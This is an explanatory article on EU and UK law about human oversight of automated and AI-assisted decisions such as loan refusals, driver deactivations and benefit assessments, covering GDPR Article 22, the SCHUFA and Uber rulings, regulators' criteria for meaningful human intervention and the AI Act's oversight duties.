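# Human oversight and the right to review of AI-based decisions

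## Decisions made with AI and the two points for a human check

Banks, employers, welfare offices and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a benefit or an account. Laws on such decisions often require a person to be involved somewhere in the process. Human oversight means that a person supervises the system while an organisation uses it. A right to review lets someone who has received a decision ask for a person to reconsider it. People often confuse the two, but they happen at different times and serve different purposes.

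### One refused loan

A woman applies for an €8,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank runs her income, debts and repayment history through a credit-scoring system it bought from a software company. The system estimates how likely she is to default. Her score is below the bank's cut-off, and she receives a refusal within minutes.

The software company is the provider. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a 2024 regulation, this term covers any company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, according to *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that built its scoring system in-house would be both. Although *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius,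 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, points out that others may have already made many important choices about a system that an organisation deploys, the organisation still chose to use it.

The overseer is someone in the bank's credit department whose job is to watch what the system produces and to correct or stop it. The overseer is always a natural person, the legal term for a human being rather than a company. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's duties, says the bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The applicant is the affected person, a term that is not among the 68 definitions in the AI Act as the EU adopted it.

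The first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, called the deployer the "user", as do papers about that draft, such as *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022). In those texts, the "user" is the bank, not the applicant, even though she uses the bank's website. In data protection law, the bank is the controller, because it decides why and how to process her data, and the applicant is the data subject.

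### Before the refusal and after it

The refusal takes effect when the bank sends it. Before then, an employee can carry out a human check by looking at the score and the file and either letting the refusal go out or holding it back. Afterwards, the applicant can ask the bank for a human review, in which a person examines the decision again. The term for this in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is "human intervention".

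The European Commission made the same distinction in its 2020 White Paper on AI, with examples that Lazcoz and de Hert reproduce. Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, so the system's output has no effect until a person validates it. An AI system may reject a credit card application by itself, provided that a human can review the rejection afterwards.

A check happens whether or not the applicant knows about it, while a review happens only if she asks for one. Often she won't know about the check, because the GDPR gives her no right to learn about the person who checked the score before she was refused. The reviewer can know more than the checker did, because the applicant can supply information missing from the file. For example, an unpaid debt may belong to someone with the same name, or she may have started a better-paid job last month. Under the EU data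 protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, a reviewer should consider such information. Lazcoz and de Hert find no other difference between the guidelines' expectations for the checker and the reviewer.

The two checks also differ in the errors they can reveal. Reuben Binns, whose argument Lazcoz and de Hert take up, observes that people contest wrongful refusals but have no reason to contest wrongful approvals. A bank that relied on reviews alone would hear from creditworthy applicants it had turned away, mostly those with the time and means to complain, but never from people it should not have lent to. A check before the decision can in principle catch both kinds of error, and it does not depend on the affected person complaining.

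Lazcoz and de Hert trace the two points to two fears of losing control. The first is that organisations lose control over their own decisions when they rely on a machine. The check is meant to discipline them by making the bank examine what it is doing and take responsibility for it. The second is that individuals lose influence over decisions that shape their lives, and the review is meant to protect them. Lazcoz and de Hert think lawyers have neglected the discipline of organisations and should emphasise it more, since individuals are often in a poor position to contest anything. Binns's point supports them, but the review is still needed because a bank can run an excellent check on a file that contains another woman's debt.

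### What accountability means

Discipline at the first point is a matter of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the term more narrowly than politicians do, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition also fits a bank. The bank is the actor, and the forum might be a data protection authority, a court or an ombudsman. If an authority asks how the bank makes sure that its scores are right, the bank has to explain and then answer further questions. If its answers are poor, it may have to pay a fine or change the system. Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without having the power to punish.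 Consequences only have to be possible, but without that possibility the bank would just be providing information. Transparency is not enough either. The bank can publish a description of its scoring model without answering to anyone, because no particular forum has to examine it.

On this definition, an employee's check does not by itself make the bank accountable, because the employee answers to a manager and both work for the bank. But the check can give the bank someone who has looked at the cases and a record to produce when an outside forum asks. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for following the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does so. Lazcoz and de Hert accordingly call human involvement meaningful when the controller can show that the people it assigned contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing. Accountability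 in Bovens's sense looks back at what an actor has done, but he adds that it also works through anticipation. A bank that expects to be questioned therefore has a reason to check before it refuses.

The applicant is a weak forum. She can ask for a review and argue her case, but she cannot fine the bank, and the bank employs the reviewer. Her request leads to full accountability only if she can take the outcome to an authority or a court.

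### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

Legal limits on automated decisions are older than modern machine learning. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiled them. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

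The EU took up the French rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Member states had to give everyone the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for example on their creditworthiness. The Commission's drafting papers, which Lazcoz and de Hert examined, contain both of the fears described above. In 1990 the Commission wrote that powerful institutions deprive people of influence when they decide solely on the basis of someone's "data shadow". In 1992 it warned that a human decision-maker may attach too much weight to the output of sophisticated software because it looks objective, and so abdicate his own responsibilities. The second warning concerns a human who is already part of the process, so doubts about the human check date back to the drafting of the European rule.

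Article 15 of the directive had little effect. Authorities rarely enforced it, few people understood it well, and organisations easily got round it. Article 22 of the GDPR replaced it in 2018. The directive covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, whereas Article 22 covers any solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22 also explicitly includes a right to human intervention, while the directive mentioned only arrangements that let people put their point of view.

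Article 22 covers both points for a human check. The EU's data protection authorities read its first paragraph as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation can avoid the prohibition by giving a human a real part in the decision before it takes effect. The second paragraph lets an organisation decide without a human if a contract makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on contract or consent, the third paragraph entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert regard the right to contest as the core of that paragraph and human intervention as a means to it.

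### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR binds public and private controllers and the firms that process data on their behalf. It covers organisations established in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It applies when they process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, with any technology, even a spreadsheet. Article 22 applies only to decisions that are made without meaningful human involvement and seriously affect someone. An example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

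The AI Act binds providers and deployers of AI systems, whether or not the systems handle personal data. Its human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, includes among these the systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those that detect financial fraud. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, includes the exemption for people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a man who asks a chatbot whether to lend money to his brother has no duties as a deployer.

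*EU AI Act*, a chart by Fazlioglu (2026) for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights mixed in, and the GDPR as a law that enshrines rights directly. The AI Act's duties therefore apply to a bank's scoring system before the bank has refused anyone, while Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a particular person. A loan decision can fall under both sets of rules, either one, or neither.

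| Loan decision | Article 22 GDPR | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| An AI credit score leads to the automatic refusal of a private customer | Applies | Apply |
| A fixed formula, written by bank staff, automatically refuses a private customer | Applies | Do not apply |
| An employee weighs an AI credit score with the rest of a private customer's file and decides | Does not apply | Apply |
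| An AI credit score leads to the automatic refusal of a limited company | Does not apply | Do not apply |

The AI Act does not cover the fixed formula because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, and a formula whose rules were all written by people does not do this. Where an employee decides, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still governs the customer's data. Neither set of rules protects the limited company because both concern natural persons, although this can change if the bank also scores the company's owner.

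### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers loosely use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" to describe a person's role in a decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it.

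If the bank's software holds every refusal in a queue until an employee releases it, the employee is in the loop. This is true even if each release is routine and takes two seconds, because no refusal can go out without the employee's approval. If the software sends each refusal after ten minutes unless the employee stops it, the employee is on the loop. On a day when the employee is ill, the queue would hold back every refusal, while the ten-minute window would let them all go out.

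An employee on the loop who watches decisions live, or who can stop some of the day's refusals before the bank sends them as a batch, can still change the outcome for a particular applicant. One who audits last week's refusals can only change how the system treats later applicants. Baum and Laux also count people as on the loop if they set limits in advance and revise them after seeing the results, for instance a rule that the system may not refuse anyone whose file is incomplete. A review at the applicant's request comes after the refusal has taken effect, and Lazcoz and de Hert call the reviewer a human "out of the loop".

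Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. In Baum and Laux's analysis, oversight under the AI Act instead means a person on the loop who is also prepared and able to intervene effectively. A bank may well give both jobs to one employee, who must then sign off individual refusals and also notice when the whole process, including those sign-offs, goes wrong. Baum and Laux treat this overlap as a design problem that the organisation must address in how it sets up the system and informs the employee.

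A person can be part of the causal chain behind a decision without exercising judgement. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may rubber-stamp a computer's recommendation because they lack time, context or skill, or follow it to limit their own responsibility. An employee who releases each refusal in two seconds is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the refusal falls outside Article 22 only if the employee's involvement was meaningful.

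## When a decision counts as made by a human

Whether an employee's sign-off counts as meaningful depends on how courts and regulators read Article 22(1) of the GDPR. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. The court held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

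### What Article 22(1) covers

The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, partly because recital 71, an explanatory passage at the front of the regulation, mentions that a decision may include a "measure". The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also reads it broadly in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the government on software that selects tax returns for inspection. It counts any choice a system makes that has consequences for an individual as a decision. On a narrower reading, a computer could seriously affect people without making a "decision", and they would have no protection.

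The condition about effects excludes much more. A legal effect changes someone's legal position, as a tax assessment, a fine or a permit does. Other effects must be comparably serious, which depends on the case. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a routine inspection that takes up some extra time does not normally affect a taxpayer significantly. A higher risk of serious consequences can, and so can effects that last for years, recur or affect her other dealings. Article 22 can cover an automatic approval as well as a refusal, because the test is whether this type of decision can affect people significantly, not whether it harmed the person concerned.

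The conditions can apply differently to different parts of a single process, as with the tax returns. Software profiles every return for risk and selects some for an official to check. The selection itself changes nobody's legal position. An official examines each selected return and sets the tax, so Article 22 in principle does not apply. For the remaining returns, the software sets the tax, which has a legal effect. However, Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions that are not based on profiling, and the authority treats the tax calculation as separate from the risk profile. If the tax office automatically stored a risk flag or shared it for other purposes before any official had looked at it, that would soon count as a significant effect and would need a specific law.

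A decision can be "solely automated" even if an employee is involved. The EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the relevant passage. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The person has to have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 does not apply if the system in effect makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

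### SCHUFA and the lender's signature

SCHUFA is a private company that tells its business customers how likely a consumer is to pay what she owes. It assigns her to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts her behaviour from theirs. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the actual decisions.

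OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in her legal protection. If the lender alone counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know it.

The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision. Treating it as mere preparation for the lender's decision would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The score's effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. Calculating a score therefore counts as an automated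 decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, and it is lawful only under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2).

A bank employee's signature is not in itself a defence for a credit agency. No human takes part in calculating the score, and if the bank follows the score almost every time, the decision about the applicant has effectively been made before her file reaches an employee. But if staff weigh the score against other information, and a low score often does not determine the outcome, then the bank does not draw strongly on the score and the agency has not made a decision under Article 22. An agency that wants to know whether the article applies to it therefore has to find out how its customers use its scores.

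The CJEU did not need to answer the separate question of the bank's own refusal. A bank that runs its own scoring system, like the one that refused the €8,000 loan, is responsible for both the score and the refusal. No outside agency shares that responsibility, so whether the refusal counts as a human decision depends on whether the bank's employee had a real influence on it.

The court gave no percentage to define "strongly". According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), it relied on the description it had received from the German court. The ruling is clear for banks that follow scores in almost all cases, but not for those that follow them in, say, seven cases out of ten.

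### Uber's risk team in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by London drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted information about the algorithms that managed their work, and some also challenged the loss of their accounts. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court regarded these processes on the two platforms as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, estimating the probability of fraud, and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud.

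Some of these decisions, though they look minor for a single ride, affected drivers through repetition, because each one influenced how much work a driver received and therefore what he earned. An accusation of fraud could also lead to a report to the licensing authority or the loss of a taxi licence. In the Ola case, the drivers asked about fraud scores, earning profiles and the allocation of journeys. According to WageIndicator's summary, one of the questions before the court was whether such outputs affected them significantly. The court ordered Ola to provide the information.

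Uber told four drivers that it was deactivating their accounts because of fraud and that its decision was final. It argued in court that people had made these decisions. *Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the procedure that Uber put forward. Software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then examined each case under internal protocols, which required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, by the law firm De Clercq, reports that the two had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account. Before the appeal, the district court had accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

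The appeal court found Uber's description of its procedure insufficient because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted them or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation ruling, adds that the team worked in Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures for cases the team had decided after talking to the driver. Uber had therefore failed to show that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023), one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer. The court held that all three deactivations were solely automated and breached Article 22. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible that a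 person had really been involved.

The two Amsterdam courts heard much the same account of the same team but reached opposite results because they differed over proof. The appeal court found only that Uber could not show what the people in Kraków had contributed to three particular decisions, not that they had done nothing. Two signatures and a set of protocols were not enough. An interview was good evidence of involvement, but the EU guidelines do not require one. A company that checks cases on paper could therefore still succeed if it kept a record of what its staff considered and why they agreed with the software.

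The drivers won but did not immediately get what they had asked for. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. In a later collective claim over pay, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' fees and allocating rides without human intervention.

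### What regulators look for

Courts rule only on the cases that people bring, but regulators have to tell organisations in advance what counts as a real human check. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

Authority means the power to alter the outcome. The AEPD gives the counterexample of a prison officer who handles a parole application that includes an algorithmic prediction of reoffending. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so his involvement adds nothing. A person can also have formal power but be unable to use it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of Dutch guidance, describes a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. He sees at once that it concerns the wrong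 person, but nobody has shown him how to correct it in the system.

A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the software. To dispute an automated diagnosis, a reviewer needs training in the relevant medical specialty and knowledge of where the system tends to go wrong. The Dutch authority expects at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results, because without it the reviewer would have to redo the whole assessment to judge the output. Where nobody has both kinds of knowledge, the authority suggests a team of people who know the cases and people who know the algorithm.

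Capacity depends largely on information and time. The person should be able to consider things the algorithm missed, for example that an address field is empty because the applicant's address is protected, or that a suspiciously large amount is due to a misplaced comma. The Dutch draft warns that a decision may still be solely automated if staff have no discretion to judge whether additional facts matter. The AEPD illustrates the time problem with an official who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or about 21 pages a minute. Neither authority sets a minimum time per case, and the Dutch draft says the right amount depends on the context.

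Independence and diligence are harder to observe. An organisation that has invested heavily in a system may discourage its staff from questioning the system's outputs or limit how many they can dispute. The Dutch draft gives the example of an insurance intermediary that instructs its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A person may also get used to agreeing with the system.

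The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pays more attention than the Spanish authority to what appears on the screen. A red risk score or a label such as "potential fraudster" can fix a reviewer's opinion before they open the file, and a yes-or-no button removes the tailored solutions that an official might have found without the system. The Dutch authority suggests having staff decide some cases before the algorithm does and comparing the results, or mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select, so that staff cannot assume every case is suspicious. The final guidance followed in July 2025. It again covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to the announcement of its publication, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The draft was explicitly not a checklist, and an organisation could tick every item and still have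 staff who never change a decision.

The United Kingdom has put the test into legislation. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone who applies this definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The article does not define "meaningful" or specify how much weight profiling should have, so the regulator and the courts must again work out the details.

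ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention". Human involvement is the part that people play while the decision is being made. Human intervention is the review that a person can request after a solely automated decision, so its availability depends on the human involvement in the original decision. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because the Dutch authority uses one of them for both stages.

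### A clerk, a recruiter and a caseworker

Suppose a bank clerk confirms 400 credit scores in a working day, or one every 72 seconds. His screen shows a name, a score and a button. The bank's manual allows him to override a score, but he has no file to consult and has never done it. This is almost exactly the case the EU guidelines describe. The refusals are solely automated, and the manual would help the bank no more than the protocols helped Uber. More training would change little. The clerk needs the file, time to read it and a realistic possibility of reaching a different result.

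A recruiter receives a ranked shortlist of 15 from software that has processed 300 applications. She never sees the other 285, so no human has considered those applicants, however carefully she treats the 15. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 is about. Because the ranking decides the outcome for everyone below the cut-off, the employer should not succeed in arguing that it only prepares the recruiter's decision. SCHUFA made much the same argument, which failed for the same reason. The rejections are still solely automated decisions even if the software applied a sensible criterion, such as a minimum number of years of experience.

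If the recruiter reads the 15 shortlisted applications and feels free to invite number 14 instead of number 2, a human makes the choice. If she has only names and ranks, she can do little except follow the order, and Article 22 may well apply to the shortlisted candidates too. A single hiring round can therefore include both human and automated decisions, and the candidates will not know which kind they received.

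The caseworker has the strongest claim to be a real decision-maker. She reads the whole file on a housing benefit application, rings the applicant about a missing bank statement and writes down her reasons. The system's risk score is one of many things she considers. She has the authority and time to disagree with it, and Article 22 does not apply to her decision.

Suppose a caseworker reads every file and agrees with the score in 95 cases out of 100. Under the regulators' criteria, the high agreement rate need not matter, because she considered each case. In the SCHUFA case, however, an almost constant link between low scores and refusals was enough to show that lenders drew strongly on the score. Such a link can arise because staff defer to the score or because the score is usually right, and the CJEU did not have to determine which. A score bought from an outside agency could therefore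 count as a decision even if a conscientious caseworker examined every file. The Dutch suggestion that staff decide some cases before seeing the output would provide some evidence of whether she defers to the score. If her decisions matched it just as often when she hadn't seen it, she was probably not just following it. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence, are a reason not to assume that she judged independently just because she read the file.

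### The gap for AI-assisted decisions

Article 22 gives people the rights to a human review and to contest the outcome only when a decision is solely automated. A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the article, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed when it published its guidance. An applicant whose caseworker was meaningfully involved in the decision therefore has neither right under Article 22. The ICO takes the same view of the UK rules and adds that this holds even when the decision has significant effects.

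The deactivation of the Uber driver who had an interview fell outside Article 22 because of that interview. He also failed to show that Uber had wrongly refused him information, while the three drivers whom nobody had contacted won on both points. The result is defensible, since he at least had a conversation before losing his account, but the law gave him no right to have a second person reconsider the interviewer's conclusions.

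A token check is hard to detect from outside, because the organisation may describe it as meaningful and the affected person sees only the letter. The Uber drivers had a union and a specialist lawyer, and they still needed an appeal to successfully challenge the company's description. Even a public body can find it hard to say what its own staff contribute. In 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, asked the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools. In its response, the Belastingdienst summarised the authority's concerns. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it, two possibilities that an outsider cannot tell apart.

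Rights to information do not necessarily help, because the Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions also covers only solely automated ones. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) objects that the English and French texts of the provision also permit a broader reading, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. On the Amsterdam reading, a person may be unable to establish her right to this information without already knowing how the decision was made.

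Metikoš favours the Austrian approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, and the person affected then has just as much interest in an explanation. His argument concerns explanations, but it also applies to review. It may be stronger there, because even a careful caseworker can miss a mistake in the file that the applicant could point out to a reviewer. If the right covered AI-assisted decisions, she would also not have to prove that the first check was a sham, which she is badly placed to do.

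One serious objection to giving everyone a right to review, even when a human was involved in the decision, is that it could discourage organisations from involving people in the first place. Article 22 does not apply when people are properly involved, but an organisation that owed everyone a review regardless might decide that the first human check was a waste of money. It could automate every decision and have staff look only at the cases of people who complain, leaving out everyone else. The objection is strongest for businesses that can rely on the contract or consent exceptions. Others cannot simply drop the human check, because full automation would then be prohibited.

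"AI-assisted" is also hard to define. Most office decisions involve software, and if a spam filter or search function triggered a review, the right would cover nearly everything. If the right covered only decisions involving AI, two tenants with equally mistaken refusals would have different rights because one housing association used a risk score and the other relied on an employee's judgment. Some people would conclude that rights of appeal belong in banking, employment and administrative law, where they can apply to every decision regardless of the tools used. That is reasonable for public authorities, whose decisions people can often challenge anyway, but less so for private lenders or employers that have no comparable duty to reconsider.

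When a caseworker has already heard the applicant and considered her evidence, a second official may just repeat the work at public expense, with biases of his own. This is a good argument against giving everyone a review, but it does not apply to an applicant whose file was read without her knowledge. It would therefore be more defensible to extend the right to review only to significant decisions in which a system's output played a determining role and nobody had heard the person beforehand. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation, but not a review, of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including ones that a human made.

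A limited right of this kind would take its threshold from the SCHUFA judgment. It would also share a weakness of that judgment, which is that only the organisation knows how closely its staff follow the system. Unless the organisation had to prove that its staff did not follow the system closely, applicants would have to argue about how decisions were made in an office they had never seen, as the Uber drivers did at first.

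## What organisations that use AI must do to oversee it

The AI Act's oversight duties depend on what a system is for, so the Act still covers a system when a caseworker's involvement takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission wrote in draft guidelines in May 2026 that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a lawyers' guide for businesses. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But any other reading would be odd, because a system would lose its high-risk status as soon as someone oversaw it, and the Act would then no longer require that oversight.

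The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk of harm. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### What the provider must build

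*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the company that makes a high-risk AI system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can expect some busy employers to reject everyone below the top 15 without reading their applications.

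The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. For example, a benefits system might hold back every recommended refusal until a caseworker has opened the file, or the provider's instructions might tell the benefits office to have someone who understands irregular income check each refusal of a self-employed applicant. Article 14 allows either kind of measure, or a combination, as long as the measures are proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both exam software and border control, but it also lets a provider leave difficult parts of oversight to an office it may know little about. Even if the provider installs an override button, it cannot ensure that caseworkers have time to read the file before deciding whether to use it.

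An organisation can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report lists three ways: putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or creating an AI agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs. A personnel department that sets up a general chatbot to sift CVs would therefore have to meet Article 14 itself. The original provider normally has to give the new one technical documentation, access for testing and information about known failures. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes an exception for a provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the department might get little help from the chatbot's maker.

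### Five abilities in a benefits office and a hiring team

Article 14(4) lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They are easier to understand through two examples, a caseworker who sees a fraud-risk score for each housing benefit application and a recruiter who receives a ranking of 300 applicants.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The caseworker needs to know, for example, that the provider tested the score mainly on people with regular salaries, so it is less reliable for a taxi driver whose income changes every month. Monitoring is harder for her, because if an update doubles the number of high scores in one district, she may see only three odd files that week. Someone in the office needs combined figures for all caseworkers, and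 the system must be able to produce them.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. If a system scores applicants, for example, its provider could put a warning on the screen or in the training material, or it could hide the score until the caseworker has noted her own view. Article 14 requires only that the system enable her to remain aware of the bias, so a warning might be enough to comply. Hiding the score would probably do more for the applicant, since a caseworker can know about automation bias and still follow the score.

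The third ability is interpreting the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that an applicant has an 80% probability of fraud, or only that their risk is higher than that of 80% of other applicants. A label such as "high risk" can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and the system marks 100 as high risk, including 15 of the 20. A caseworker who reads "high risk" as "probably fraud" will be wrong about 85 of those 100. Ranks can mislead the recruiter in a similar way, because candidates 15 and 16 may differ by a fraction of a point even though only one of them made the shortlist.

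Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The caseworker might set the score aside for a woman whose records are incomplete because she fled a violent partner. The recruiter cannot reverse the ranking of application number 212 if the software has hidden everyone below the cut-off or has already emailed their rejections. Employees who are allowed to override the output will probably do so rarely if agreeing takes one click but disagreeing requires a written justification and a manager's approval.

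The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. For a machine in a factory, a safe state usually means that nothing moves. In a benefits system, people would miss their rent if all payments stopped, so a sensible design would continue existing payments and send new applications to a manual queue. Stopping the hiring team's system should at least hold back the rejection emails. The caseworker probably won't have permission to halt the whole office's system, so the office has to give that power to someone she can reach quickly.

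### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The Act defines these as systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An example would be a camera at a stadium entrance that compares every face with a list of banned fans. The definition would not cover a phone that checks its owner's face, because the phone makes a one-to-one comparison to verify a claimed identity.

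The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If one stadium steward confirms a match and another glances at the same screen and agrees, arguably only one of them has verified it. Suppose each steward wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors were independent, both would confirm the same false match only once in a hundred. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because the software picks out faces that resemble each other, and a close resemblance is likely to fool both stewards.

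The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception has to come from the law, so a police force cannot decide for itself that a second check is disproportionate. But the exception covers uses in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, while a stadium must still have a second steward confirm a match.

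Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, police who use remote biometric identification on recorded material in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person must seek authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must also document each use in the police file and report annually to the relevant authorities.

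Article 5 is stricter about live identification by the police in public places. It allows this only where strictly necessary for certain aims, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The police must get authorisation first or, in urgent cases, request it within 24 hours. For both live and recorded material, no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output. At least one human must therefore be involved in the decision, even where national law has removed the need for a second verifier.

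### What the deployer must do every day

Article 26 requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the provider's instructions. The deployer can decide how to use its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures, but it cannot drop a measure because it turns out to be expensive. If the instructions call for a trained person to read every recommended refusal, a benefits office can choose between two full-time overseers and ten part-time ones, but it cannot have them read only a sample.

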